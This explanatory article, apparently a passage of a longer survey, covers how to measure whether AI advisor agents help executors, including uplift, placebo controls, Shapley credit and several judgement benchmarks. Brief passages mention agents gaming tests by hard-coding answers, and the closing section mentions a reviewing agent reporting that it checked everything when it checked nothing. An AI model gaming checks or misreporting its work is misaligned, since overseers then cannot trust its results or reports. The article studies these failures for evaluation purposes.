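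The fairest comparisons use models trained to work both with and without reasoning. The Qwen3 models in Żywot's study can run with or without written reasoning, and Cheng's agent learned to act without reasoning first at some turns. Comparing two effort settings is also safer than comparing thinking with no thinking, though it measures only the value of the extra thinking. An advisor is easier to test fairly, because an executor that receives no advice is doing its ordinary job.

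## Crediting an agent that only advises

In April, Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced an advisor tool that separates thinking from acting almost completely. The advisor calls no tools and writes nothing that the user sees, so it is worth its price only if it changes what the executor does.

### How a run works

The developer adds the advisor to the executor's list of tools. Anthropic describes what happens next:

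1. The executor works on the task until it decides to ask for help. It then calls the advisor, but it can't put a question in the call, which is always empty.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the full transcript, including the instructions, the tool results and whatever the executor has written so far.
3. The advisor thinks, then writes a plan, a correction or a recommendation to stop.
4. The server drops the advisor's thinking and passes on only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens.
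5. The executor carries on, and can ask again later.

Because every call is empty, part of the advisor's job is to work out from the transcript what the executor is stuck on.

### What else changed besides the advice

Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 problems in nine programming languages. The pair also cost 11.9% less per task. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions, an Opus advisor raised the score of the weaker Haiku 4.5 from 19.7% to 41.2%.

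The lower bill is surprising because the advised setup added a second, more expensive model. Good advice could explain it by saving the executor some failed attempts. But the footnotes to the announcement describe two other differences that could also have lowered the bill. Sonnet alone ran with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to think, while the advised Sonnet ran with thinking turned off. The advised Sonnet also got a system prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding.

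Settings like these can produce effects of this size. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports cutting the cost of running SWE-bench Verified by about 24% just by lowering the model's effort setting and asking for shorter output. Prompt wording also matters. In Anthropic's internal tests, one prompt raised the pass rate of a Haiku executor with an advisor by about 7.5 points on coding tasks, and a similar prompt lowered accuracy by about 4 points on web research. Much of the recommended coding prompt tells the executor when to consult the advisor, which it is fair to count as part of the product. But the prompt also tells the executor to look around before editing and to save its work before declaring it finished, which could help an agent without an advisor.

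These differences don't necessarily exaggerate the advisor's contribution. Turning off thinking may well have lowered the advised Sonnet's score, in which case the advice was worth more than 2.7 points. The gap could also be partly due to chance. Each arm made five attempts at each of the 300 problems, and both scored in the low-to-mid seventies. If all 1,500 attempts per arm were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. But the attempts aren't independent, because each arm tried every problem five times and both arms used the same problems, so an exact figure would require the results for each problem.

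The Haiku result is much stronger. All the BrowseComp runs had thinking turned off, neither Haiku arm used the coding prompt, and the gap of 21.5 points is about 12 standard errors, so access to the advisor clearly helped. But Opus could think before it advised, while Haiku on its own had to work without thinking. Haiku might have made some of the same gain without an advisor if it had been allowed to think.

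A cleaner test would run the executor with and without thinking, and in each case with and without the advisor. It would use the same model version, effort setting, tools, time limit, problems and instructions throughout, except for instructions that concern the advisor. It would also compare all the runs in each arm, not only those in which the executor asked for help, because executors probably ask more often when a task is going badly.

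Resampling can measure the effect of a single piece of advice more precisely. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the evaluator starts just before the advice arrives, runs several continuations with the advice and several without, and takes the difference between the average results. The evaluator has to restore the agent's environment for each run, which is hard for a live website.

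Customers may also see an advised model's score compared with its adviser's. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Sonnet 5 advised by Fable 5 reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost. This comparison helps a customer who would otherwise buy Fable 5, but measuring what the advice added requires knowing how well Sonnet 5 does alone.

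### Uplift

Uplift is the executor's success rate with the advice minus its success rate without it. It is similar to the value of a computation, but it measures the improvement in another agent's results and does not account for the resources used for thinking.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, give a formal version in a training method called TraceLift. A planner writes a piece of reasoning R for a problem P. An executor reads both and writes the final program or answer, and a checker V gives it 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The executor is frozen, which means that its parameters stay the same throughout training, so any improvement has to come from the planner. With K attempts on each side:

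success with the reasoning: p(P, R) = (1/K) · Σ V(Eₖ(P, R))

success without it: p₀(P) = (1/K) · Σ V(Eₖ(P, ∅))

uplift(P, R) = p(P, R) − p₀(P)

Here Eₖ is the executor's k-th attempt and ∅ means that the reasoning is left out. Han and colleagues used three attempts. They then combined uplift with the ordinary result and a quality score between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.5 × result + 0.5 × quality × uplift

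The quality score comes from a separate model trained on sound plans and on copies of those plans with planted errors, such as a missing edge case. In the examples below, the result is 1 when the executor succeeds with the plan and 0 when it fails.

| Plan | Passes without it | Passes with it | Uplift | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and helpful | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +0.67 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
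| Messy and helpful | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +0.67 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Clear and unnecessary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Messy and harmful | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | −0.67 | 0.3 | −0.10 |
| Clear and harmful | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | −0.67 | 0.9 | −0.30 |

The last two rows are odd because both plans do the same damage, but the better-looking one loses three times as much. The larger penalty is partly justified, since a person reviewing the plans is more likely to let a polished mistake through. But TraceLift trains the planner by comparing several plans for the same problem, so when all of them do equal harm, the worst-written one gets the best mark. An evaluator does not need to multiply the two numbers and should report them separately.

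Three attempts also give a very rough estimate. Suppose an executor solves a problem half the time and the plan makes no difference. The number of successes in three attempts with the plan will still differ from the number in three attempts without it 69% of the time, so a worthless plan will usually appear to help or hurt. These errors partly average out over thousands of training steps, but evaluating a single piece of advice takes many more than three attempts.

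Han and colleagues compared TraceLift with training the planner on execution results alone. The average gains were:

| Model family | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.61 points | 4.51 points |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.96 points | 1.69 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.44 points | 0.84 points |

TraceLift came out ahead on every benchmark with all three models, though the gains were modest and the models were small. The Qwen2.5-7B planner scored 54.9% on code with the full reward formula, 52.3% with no quality score, and 51.6% when Han and colleagues kept the quality score but removed uplift. So rewarding plans for looking good helped only when the reward also depended on whether they worked.

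Raising the number of attempts from three to five lowered the average code score by 1.7 points, even though more attempts should make the uplift estimates more accurate. Han and colleagues suggest that more averaging hides small but useful differences between plans. Alternatively, differences of a point or two between training runs may be partly luck, which would also make the smaller gains in the table less certain.

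### Advisors trained on the executor's results

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to advise larger commercial ones. The larger model acts on the advisor's written advice, and the advisor gets a reward that depends on the result.

In a tax test by Asawa and colleagues, the executor works out what a person owes from their financial details and the official filing instructions. An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini as its executor raised that model's accuracy from 64.8% to 76.8%. They then gave the same advisor to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model not used in the training, and its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%.

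The test set had only 25 cases, so the GPT-5.2 gain amounts to fewer than five tax returns. The advised model also got to revise its first attempt after receiving comments on it. A fair comparison would let the unadvised model revise its answer too.

Before training, the same kind of advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. A developer who adds an advisor without measuring uplift may therefore be making results worse.

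An advisor can also help without raising the success rate. Asawa and colleagues trained another advisor to help coding agents fix bugs in fewer steps, and tested it on 49 issues from one Python library. Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 61.2% of the issues with or without the advisor, but the advisor cut its average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4. Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 31.7 to 26.3, also with no change in its success rate. (The paper's abstract gives Pro's reduction as 24.6%, but that is Flash's figure, and Pro's was 17%.) An untrained advisor cut Flash's average further, to 13.7 steps, but Flash then resolved only 52.6% of the issues, so an evaluator needs to measure both success and steps.

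Training also changed the advice. For a bug in a property called `statistics`, the untrained advisor wrote a general four-part plan, with headings like "Inspect the statistics property". The trained advisor gave the executor a single command that finds every line of code containing "statistics".

In October 2026, Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, used uplift to choose between versions of an advisor. A stronger model looked back over an agent's graded runs and wrote the advice that would have helped, and a small advisor learned to write similar advice without seeing the grades. Training produced several versions of the advisor. The obvious way to choose one is to see whose advice is most like the stronger model's. Koyluoglu instead ran the agent with each version's advice on held-out tasks and kept the version with the highest paired lift:

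lift = average over tasks of (score with advice − score without advice on the same task)

This is a better test, because advice can be correct and still make no difference. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when it books. Detailed advice on searching would be valid but change nothing, while a reminder to look up the number would prevent the failure. If advice were scored by how closely it resembled an expert's, the two could get the same score.

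With the chosen advisor, a commercial financial research agent improved from 52.9% to 56.6% on a public benchmark of 220 questions. Koyluoglu ran each condition only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### The same advisor with different executors

An advisor's uplift depends on who receives the advice. Polezhaev and colleagues tested this with questions that require an agent to combine facts from several passages. They used two advisors: Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that they simply asked for advice, and a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained to advise.

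| Executor | No advice | Advised by Kimi K3 | Advised by the trained small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

Kimi K3 helped the two weakest executors and apparently hurt the two strongest, including itself. The drop for Qwen3.8-27B could be chance, because each score has a standard error of nearly three points, but Kimi K3's own drop probably isn't. The small model helped all four, although it had trained with only the first of them. Doing a task well and advising on it well are evidently different skills, so an advisor's benchmark scores are a poor guide to its uplift.

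One reason for the variation is that executors have different weaknesses. On a set of web research questions, Polezhaev and colleagues found that a small executor tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and benefited most from suggestions to search further. A larger one tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and benefited most from being told to stop. Either suggestion could be useless or harmful if given to the other executor.

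Another reason is that strong executors need less help. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor for translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and scored the translations out of 100 for similarity to a correct version. The advisor added 12.7 points for GPT-4o mini, 4.9 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 1.6 for GPT-5, which already came close to a human expert. Anthropic also says its advisor helps less as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

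Uplift is a suitable measure of an advisor for a customer, who has a particular executor and wants to know whether the advisor improves it. If the executor would have succeeded anyway, zero is the right answer. Uplift is less suitable for a developer who wants to know how good the advisor is in general. An advisor that correctly diagnoses a hundred faults and one that writes nothing both get an uplift of zero if the executor would have found all the faults itself. The developer should therefore test the advisor with several executors, on tasks that each of them sometimes fails.

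Testing an advisor only on tasks the executor has failed can make useless advice look helpful. Suppose an executor has a 50% chance of solving each task, and the evaluator keeps only the tasks the executor failed on its first attempt. If the executor tries them again with useless advice, it will solve about half of them, and the advisor will seem to have raised its success rate from 0% to 50%. To avoid this, the evaluator has to rerun the executor on the chosen tasks without advice and compare the advised runs with those new runs.

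An advisor can also get a high uplift by doing the whole job. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on a short, self-contained problem, an advisor's best strategy is to write out the full solution for the executor to copy. The uplift is real, but it measures the advisor's skill at solving problems rather than at advising. They therefore restrict their method to longer tasks that need tools, where the advisor can't know what the executor will find.

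### Placebo advice

An advisor's message may also produce uplift for reasons other than its content. It makes the executor pause, adds text for it to process and often prompts it to check its work. Medical trials deal with a similar problem by giving one group a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. Placebo advice would be a message with the same length, style and timing as the real advice, but with no useful information about the task.

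Suppose an executor repairs a login fault 50% of the time without advice, 56% with placebo advice and 70% with real advice. The total uplift is 20 points. Six points come from receiving a message at all, and 14 come from what the message says.

Writing a good placebo is difficult. The easiest method is to reuse advice from another task, which Agrawal and colleagues call donor advice. They use it to decide which advice is worth learning from. Their advisor model estimates how likely the executor's response was with the real advice, with donor advice, and with no advice. If the real advice changes the estimate no more than donor advice typically does, it probably had little influence. But they never send donor advice to the executor, so this doesn't show how the executor would perform with it. The executor might perform badly, because advice from another task could send it looking for files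 that don't exist, and the real advice would then seem better than it is.

General advice such as "read the code before you change it" is less likely to mislead, but it may be useful. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Koyluoglu found that general advice to inspect all the option buttons and click every required one didn't help a small executor. Telling it exactly which size button to click raised its score by 8.9 points. The specific information mattered, but the advisor didn't need to think to provide it, because a simple text-matching rule can copy the size from the customer's request. Even a perfect placebo test shows only that the content of the advice was useful, not that producing it took any reasoning.

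None of these studies gave the executor placebo advice as long as the real advice, but several have controls that come close. The untrained tax advisor also gave GPT-4.1 mini extra text and a second attempt, but accuracy fell, so those extras can't explain the trained advisor's success. Polezhaev's small model improved Qwen3-4B by only 1.7 points before being trained and by 25.3 points afterwards. In Han and colleagues' study, TraceLift's plans averaged 136 tokens, against 166 for the planner trained on results alone, so longer plans can't account for TraceLift's gains.

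Testing whether extra computation alone explains an advisor's benefit requires a separate control, in which the executor works alone and uses the advisor's budget for more work of its own. Koyluoglu's finance agent has a high-effort mode that comes close to this control. It scored 56.0% at $1.81 per question, while the agent with the advisor scored 56.6% at $1.14. The scores are too close to show which setup is more accurate, but the one with the advisor cost 37% less.

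The timing of advice can matter as much as its content. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a weaker Gemini model as the executor and a stronger one as the advisor. The researchers trained a small controller to decide when the executor should get advice, and compared this with giving advice at random moments.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Consultations per run |
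|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0% | 0 |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0% | 2.5 |
| Advice when the controller chose | 48.0% | 2.8 |
| Stronger model does the work itself | 62.0% | none needed |

With the same advisor and nearly the same number of consultations, better timing added 20 points. The exact figure is uncertain with only 50 tasks. Still, the random arm is a good control for extra text and computation, and its result suggests that these account for at most 10 of the 30 points of uplift. More than half of the controller's consultations came just before the executor delivered its work, when the advisor was in effect a reviewer. Anthropic, by contrast, recommends telling the executor in its prompt that the first consultation is usually the most valuable. The study and Anthropic used different models, so both could be right, but a developer should test different timings before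 concluding that an advisor does not help.

### Dividing the credit

Uplift measures what would be lost without the advisor, but it doesn't divide the credit for a joint result. Suppose the executor alone succeeds 50% of the time, the advisor alone never succeeds because it can't act, and together they succeed 70% of the time. Removing the advisor loses 20 points, and removing the executor loses all 70. If each agent gets credit for what would be lost without it, their credits add up to 90 points, more than the 70 points they achieve together.

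The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. If the agents joined the team one at a time, each would get credit for how much the team improved when it joined. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | Credit to the advisor | Credit to the executor |
|---|---|---|
| Executor, then advisor | 70 − 50 = 20 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
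| Advisor, then executor | 0 − 0 = 0 | 70 − 0 = 70 |
| Average | 10 | 60 |

The credits now add up to 70, but the advisor has 10 points where uplift gave it 20. For two agents, with v for the success rate of whichever agents are present, the advisor's share is:

Shapley(advisor) = ½ · [v(advisor) − v(nobody)] + ½ · [v(both) − v(executor)]

The last bracket is the uplift. With more agents, the formula still averages over all the orders. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that never changes the result gets nothing, and an agent's share for two separate jobs combined is the sum of its shares for each.

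These conditions are attractive, but the rule also depends on what "the advisor alone" means. In Sowietzki's experiment, the executor alone solved 18% of the tasks and the pair solved 48%, an uplift of 30 points however "the advisor alone" is defined. If an advisor alone can't touch the files and so solves nothing, its Shapley value is 15 points and the executor's is 33. But the stronger model solved 62% of the tasks when it was allowed to do the work itself. If we use that figure for the advisor alone, the advisor's share rises to 46 points and the executor's falls to 2.

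Uplift is the better measure for deciding whether to keep an advisor. The executor will be there anyway, so the order in which the advisor joins first never arises. The Shapley value is useful when several advisors help one executor. If two of them give the same useful advice, each can have an uplift of zero, like the two reminders about null passwords, so a developer relying on uplift might remove both. If the executor counts as always present, the Shapley value splits the gain from the advice equally between the two. The developer can then see that the advice is valuable and keep the cheaper advisor.

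### When the executor ignores good advice

Both measures depend on the executor acting on the advice, which it often doesn't do. Sowietzki and colleagues had a model judge find the main cause of each failure that remained under their controller. On the coding tasks, the main cause in 58% of cases was the executor ignoring the advisor. People checked a sample and confirmed that the executor had received relevant advice but had not acted on it.

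An executor may ignore advice partly because the advisor made it vague or explained it badly. The executor's habits and the timing also matter. The executor ignored advice most often just before delivery, in 36% to 40% of cases, compared with less than 7% in customer service conversations. If an executor follows an advisor only half the time, and the advice adds 30 points when followed, the measured uplift will be about 15 points. A more cooperative executor could double that figure with the same advice.

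The evaluator has to check the advisor's diagnosis against the real fault, as with the mistyped call in the login example. Evaluators can't solve the problem by comparing runs in which the executor followed the advice with runs in which it didn't, because advice may be easier to follow on easier tasks.

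## Testing judgement with questions that have known answers

An evaluator can test an advisor without an executor by asking it a question with a known answer. The advisor picks a direction, names a fault or reports that nothing needs changing, and the evaluator checks the reply against the known answer, whether or not anyone would have acted on it. The main difficulty is getting a reliable answer key.

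### Questions from finished runs

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Taste-Bench, a benchmark whose answer key comes from work that agents had already done. For each question, the model gets the task, the record of a run up to a decision fork, and short descriptions of two directions. It has to choose one without seeing what happened next. Pan and colleagues call the ability to choose well "taste".

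They found forks in two kinds of record:

- In parallel attempts, two runs at the same task take different directions and one ends better. For example, an agent had to repair a language model with a damaged embedding table, the part that turns tokens into numbers. One run retrained the table and cut the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from 10.5 to 7.4. The other tried multiplying the table by various constants and only reached 10.1, so retraining is the right answer.
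- In a detour, a single run takes one direction, fails, and then succeeds with another. One agent had to find the formula behind a column of numbers, Y. It had worked out that Y was roughly 1/X₄ and that the remainder, which lay between 0.54 and 1, depended on X₃. It tried adding and subtracting X₃, which failed. Then it tried each permitted function of X₃ and found that the remainder was cos X₃. The question returns to the moment before the failed attempt and offers both directions.

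The engineering runs came from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents working on SWE-bench Pro, and the research runs came from older models. GPT-5.6 Sol read the runs and proposed 4,657 forks. Its instructions told it to reject any fork where a typo, a crash or luck mostly explained the result, and 1,809 forks met all the rules. Four other models then acted as judges in two rounds:

1. The judges saw only the two directions. If all four picked the right one, Pan and colleagues discarded the question as trivial, because the wording gave the answer away. In one such question, the losing direction was to hard-code the answers to three problems and leave the rest blank. This round left 729 questions.
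2. The judges saw the whole record, including the results. Unless all four agreed with the answer key, Pan and colleagues discarded the question as undecidable. This left 502 questions, of which 390 concern engineering and 112 concern research.

### How well models choose

Swapping the order of two options changes many models' answers. Each question therefore appears twice, with the options in opposite orders, and a model has to be right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of questions. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 14 models with 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 59.5%. These figures give engineering and research equal weight. The 14 models don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

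GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by how far ahead someone at the fork would have to see before the right choice became clear.

| Where the deciding evidence is | Questions | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already in the record | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Hints in the record are enough | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| The next observation would settle it | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
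| It takes more work to find out | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The first row is the best evidence of poor judgement. An error message or a stated requirement already rules out one direction, yet the average model still gets more than a third of the questions wrong. The decline down the table is weaker evidence, because GPT-5.5 had the right answers when it sorted the questions and was also one of the models tested. It may have put some questions in the later rows because they were difficult for it.

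More reasoning didn't help much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.2% on all the questions at its lowest effort setting and 56.0% at its highest. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna went from 43.4% with no reasoning to 45.6%, and the 95% interval for that change runs from −1.6 to +6.0 points, so a modest gain is possible. Both models reasoned longest on the forks in the last row, where they did worst. They could not run a command or open a file, as a sensible engineer often would at such a fork.

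Across 11 models, Taste-Bench scores were only loosely related to scores on SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary benchmark, with a correlation of 0.63 overall and 0.37 for the engineering questions. This could mean that choosing well and finishing tasks are different skills. But with so few models, the 95% intervals are wide (0.04 to 0.89 overall and −0.30 to 0.79 for the engineering questions), so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

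### When a good choice turns out badly

Pan and colleagues define good judgement as picking the direction with the better expected result, but their answer key records what happened once. Suppose that an agent taking direction A succeeds with probability p_A, and an agent taking direction B succeeds with probability p_B. On pass-or-fail tasks, a parallel fork enters the benchmark only if one run passed and the other failed. If A is the better direction, the chance that the key says so is:

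p_A(1 − p_B) / [p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)]

| Success with A | Success with B | Chance that the key names A |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 99% |
| 75% | 25% | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 69% |
| 55% | 45% | 60% |

If every fork were like the last row, a model with perfect judgement would score 60%. The filters should remove many of these close calls, but the models that applied them could see the results, which risks outcome bias. A check by two human reviewers has the same limitation, because they read how each run ended before giving their verdicts. Of their 172 clear verdicts, 170 agreed with the key. This shows that the key matches what happened, but the answers may not have been knowable at the fork.

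In detours, which supply 330 of the 502 questions, the agent chose the second direction after learning from the failure of the first, so the comparison favours the second. A detour also enters the benchmark only because a capable agent preferred the direction that failed, so another model with equally good judgement may well prefer it too and be marked wrong. Models averaged 35.9% on engineering detours and 58.1% on parallel engineering forks.

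This selection changes how to read the 21% on late-evidence forks. That score is close to the 25% expected from guessing afresh in each order, but a model that guessed once and kept its answer when the order changed would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions. If it was equally consistent on the late-evidence forks, guessing would have earned it about 45%. It scored 21.7%, so it probably chose the losing direction on most of them.

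This could be a blind spot, or the losing direction may have been the sensible choice and happened to fail. I think the second explanation accounts for a good part of the result, because 45 of the 69 forks are detours.

Repeated branches would help to settle it. An evaluator could restart an agent at each fork and send it 50 times in each direction. The standard error of the difference in success rates would be at most 10 percentage points, so large differences would stand out, and the 69 late-evidence forks would take 6,900 runs. The evaluator could then drop forks where the directions are about equally good, and score the rest by how much a choice costs:

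regret = success rate of the better direction − success rate of the chosen direction

Choosing a 55% direction over a 60% one would lose 5 points, while choosing a 20% direction over an 80% one would lose 60. As with uplift, the rates would depend on which agent continues the run.

Repetition doesn't remove every error. If one of SWE-bench Pro's flawed tests rejects a good solution, it will reject it all 50 times. A direction can also fail every time for a reason nobody could have foreseen at the fork. To find out whether a question was answerable, the evaluator would have to give experts the same partial record and see if they beat chance. Pan and colleagues' reviewers chose a direction before they saw the results, and those first answers would make a small but useful human baseline.

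### Turning the answers into advice

Pan and colleagues also tested whether better answers lead to better work. They trained an advisor, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, to imitate the reasoning of a copy of itself that knew the right directions. Its score on engineering questions from tasks outside its training rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. They then wrote the advisor's choices into notes for an executor, a copy of the same model without this training, on 41 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the advisor hadn't trained on.

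| Notes given to the executor | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| The trained model's choices, right at 77 of 98 forks | 33.7% |
| The right choice at every fork | 39.0% |

Uplifts of 19 and 24 points are large, but the test made the advisor's job easier. The forks came from earlier runs at the same tasks, so the notes warned the executor about places where another agent had already gone wrong. On a new task, the advisor would have to find those places itself. The notes also included an instruction to run a check and read the output before submitting, which could raise the executor's success rate whichever direction the notes recommended. A better control would give the executor the same warnings and instruction, with the recommended directions picked at random.

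### Choosing between engineers' proposals

An older design uses a human decision as the answer key. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs. Some of the jobs are management tasks, in which the model reads several engineers' proposals for the same problem and scores a point if it picks the one the original manager chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 44.9% of the management tasks right and solved 26.2% of the coding tasks.

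The survey concludes that models are better at evaluating proposals than at writing code, but the two percentages aren't comparable, because guessing can get a multiple-choice question right but will almost never pass a test suite. *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,852 similar problems by much the same method, with an average of 2.63 complete proposals each. Guessing would get at least 38% of those right. SWE-Lancer's tasks may offer more options, but a score of 44.9% on them could still be only slightly better than chance.

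However, managers' choices aren't arbitrary. Tan and colleagues read 339 of the discussions and recorded the main reason for each decision. The reason was risk and safety in 42.8% of cases (for example, choosing a smaller change that was easier to verify), the depth of the fix in 29.2%, and ease of maintenance in 16.2%. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such decisions. It matched the manager's choice on 53.2% of SWE-Lancer's management tasks, compared with 44.2% for GPT-5.

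Yet when the two models chose and refined plans for a coding agent, the agent solved 55.6% of the problems with either one, so matching the manager more often didn't produce more working code. This may be because several proposals for the same problem would have worked, in which case some good choices were marked wrong.

### Finding a known defect

Planted defects can be used to test a reviewer's judgement. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models correct and broken versions of short programs, each with a written requirement. When the models had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8% of the broken programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. When they rejected a broken program, their explanation identified the planted defect 99.5% of the time, according to model judges.

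Even with these low error rates, false alarms can make up a large share of the reviewer's flags when most code is correct. If 10 of 100 programs are broken, the reviewer will flag nearly all 10 and about five correct ones, so about a third of its flags will be wrong.

The answer key needed a lot of repair before Farrag could measure this. The checking code in one source benchmark defined its tests but never ran them. Farrag audited the labels but later found faults in 79 programs that had passed the audit. The same reviewers had seemed to reject 20.3% of correct code when tested on the original programs and labels.

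Reviewing a change to a large project is much harder. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) takes bugs from SWE-bench Verified and traces each one to the earlier pull request that last changed the faulty lines. The agent reviews that pull request and succeeds if at least one of its comments identifies the bug. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the 174 bugs. Newer models may find more, but some of the bugs could be unfair targets because the last change to a line isn't always the one that broke it.

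One commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although model judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that chose a reviewer by the quality of its comments could easily pick one that misses most serious bugs. The quality ratings are also less certain than the detection rates because they rely on model judges. On 60 comments, one judge agreed with the majority of three expert developers 72% of the time, and the developers often disagreed with each other.

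An answer key that lists only the known defects makes other true findings hard to score. Pereira and colleagues count them as useful suggestions. But *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) plants five errors in each document and counts any finding that doesn't match one of them as a false alarm, even if it is a real mistake that was already there. A very thorough reviewer could therefore get a worse precision score than a careless one. The matching can also be too lenient, because a finding in the right place earns credit even if it describes the wrong problem.

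### Locating a fault without repairing it

Questions with known answers can also test an agent that diagnoses faults. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), the agent reads a report of a failure in a system that runs on several machines and names the blocks of code that caused the failure. The agent doesn't write a patch, so the benchmark can include bugs that no existing test covers.

Current results are poor. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes 275 records of faults in multi-agent systems. The best model identified the faulty component on its first attempt 31% of the time, and got both the component and the type of fault right 22% of the time.

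An agent can locate a fault correctly by guessing. *DataTrace* (2026) gives the example of a dashboard that shows $124 million instead of $127 million because exchange rates several steps earlier had not updated. An agent could blame the exchange rates without opening any tables. The benchmark therefore scores separately whether the agent identifies the cause and whether it examined the evidence that leads there. The designers can score the second because they planted the fault and know which tables and programs connect it to the dashboard.

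*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) combines the parts into a single number:

score = 100 × (0.4 × location + 0.3 × type of fault + 0.3 × reasoning process)

The process part checks whether the agent followed the fault from one service to the next and cited the right evidence at each step. With these weights, an agent that guessed the location and type correctly would get 70 out of 100 without any reasoning, while an agent that reasoned well but stopped one service short could get less. Separate scores are more informative, particularly because incomplete explanations are common. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 diagnoses and found that agents that named the right location often failed to work out how the fault spread.

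### Knowing when to leave the code alone

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the official fixes, and then gave agents the old bug reports. The right response is to change nothing except tests or documentation. The five models they tested made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases.

An agent that never edits anything would get a perfect score on these tasks. So Gloaguen and colleagues added 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already tried to fix the bug and failed. The table gives the share of tasks on which the agent left the code unchanged.

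| Model and instructions | Bug fixed (should leave alone) | Bug not fixed (should edit) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to change nothing if the bug is gone | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told to change nothing if the bug is gone | 88.5% | 93.6% |

The instruction produced the large improvement in the first column by making the agents passive, whether or not the bug was already fixed. In every row, they left the code alone at least as often when the bug was still there. The unfixed bugs were probably harder than average, since a model had already failed on them, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, there is little evidence that these agents could distinguish fixed bugs from unfixed ones. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone only about four percentage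 points more often at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, a difference that could be chance.

Agents also sometimes edit code even when they know the bug is gone. When Gloaguen and colleagues told Sonnet to reproduce the bug first, it recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When they also told it that changing nothing was acceptable, it recognised that the bug was gone about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone in 80.5% of runs.

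Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found a wider gap between judgement and action. They gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. When asked, the agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, yet most of them kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, but it then answered only one of those questions unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. A high score on judgement questions is therefore good evidence about an advisor, which only has to give a judgement, but weaker evidence about an agent that has to act on its own conclusions.

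### Checking the work behind a review

An agent reviewing a project can also give the right verdict on files it never opened. If the project has no defects, "I checked everything and found no problems" matches the answer key even if the agent checked nothing.

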